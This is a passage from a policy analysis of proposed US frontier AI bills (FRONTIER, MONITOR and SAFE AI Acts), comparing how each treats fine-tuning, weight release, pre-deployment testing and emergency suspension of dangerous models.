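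The bill also covers changes in access after launch. Its examples of a "substantial modification" include enabling a new fine-tuning capability and releasing a model's weights, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and risks before or when they deploy a substantially modified version. A company that had sold only answers from a model would therefore have to write a new report when it began to offer risky fine-tuning. This is close to what the argument about hosted fine-tuning can justify, and it still treats fine-tuning and releasing weights as different things.

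The condition about necessity leaves a gap, because a developer that thinks its new fine-tuning service is harmless could conclude that no assessment is necessary and that the change is therefore not substantial. The bill would give a new official at the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria, which could refer to the strength of the model, the training methods on offer and the number of customers.

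The bill also treats marginal risk unusually, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook or website, but not another AI model, as evidence that its model's answer adds little, so the baseline wouldn't rise with each open release. But another part of the definition covers help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from any downloadable model is publicly available. The drafters would need to settle which passage prevails.

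The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without its original lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared her version with two other proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford judged the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

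Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Its effect on hosted fine-tuning would depend largely on whether approval covers the model or each form of access. If a developer gets approval for a chat service and later publishes the weights, the original tests may not have measured much of the new risk. The same is true, to a lesser degree, if the developer adds fine-tuning. The July FRONTIER text covers these changes through its definition of substantial modification, and a licensing law would need a similar provision.

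The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go furthest. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before "internal or external deployment". A model could therefore need testing even if nobody outside the company ever used it, which none of the criteria for public availability would require. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said that companies should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use". The announcement does not define wide use or relate it to publishing weights.

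The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. If the delays that Raschka and Epoch AI estimated are right, people could probably download models as capable as today's best closed ones well before the new tests began.

The emergency powers show why a law based on capability still has to consider access. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding, last up to 90 days, and be renewable only on a fresh finding. If the developer hosts the model, such an order can end all use of it within hours, including use of fine-tuned versions. If 100,000 people have the weights, the order can close the download page, but it can't stop them from running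 their copies.
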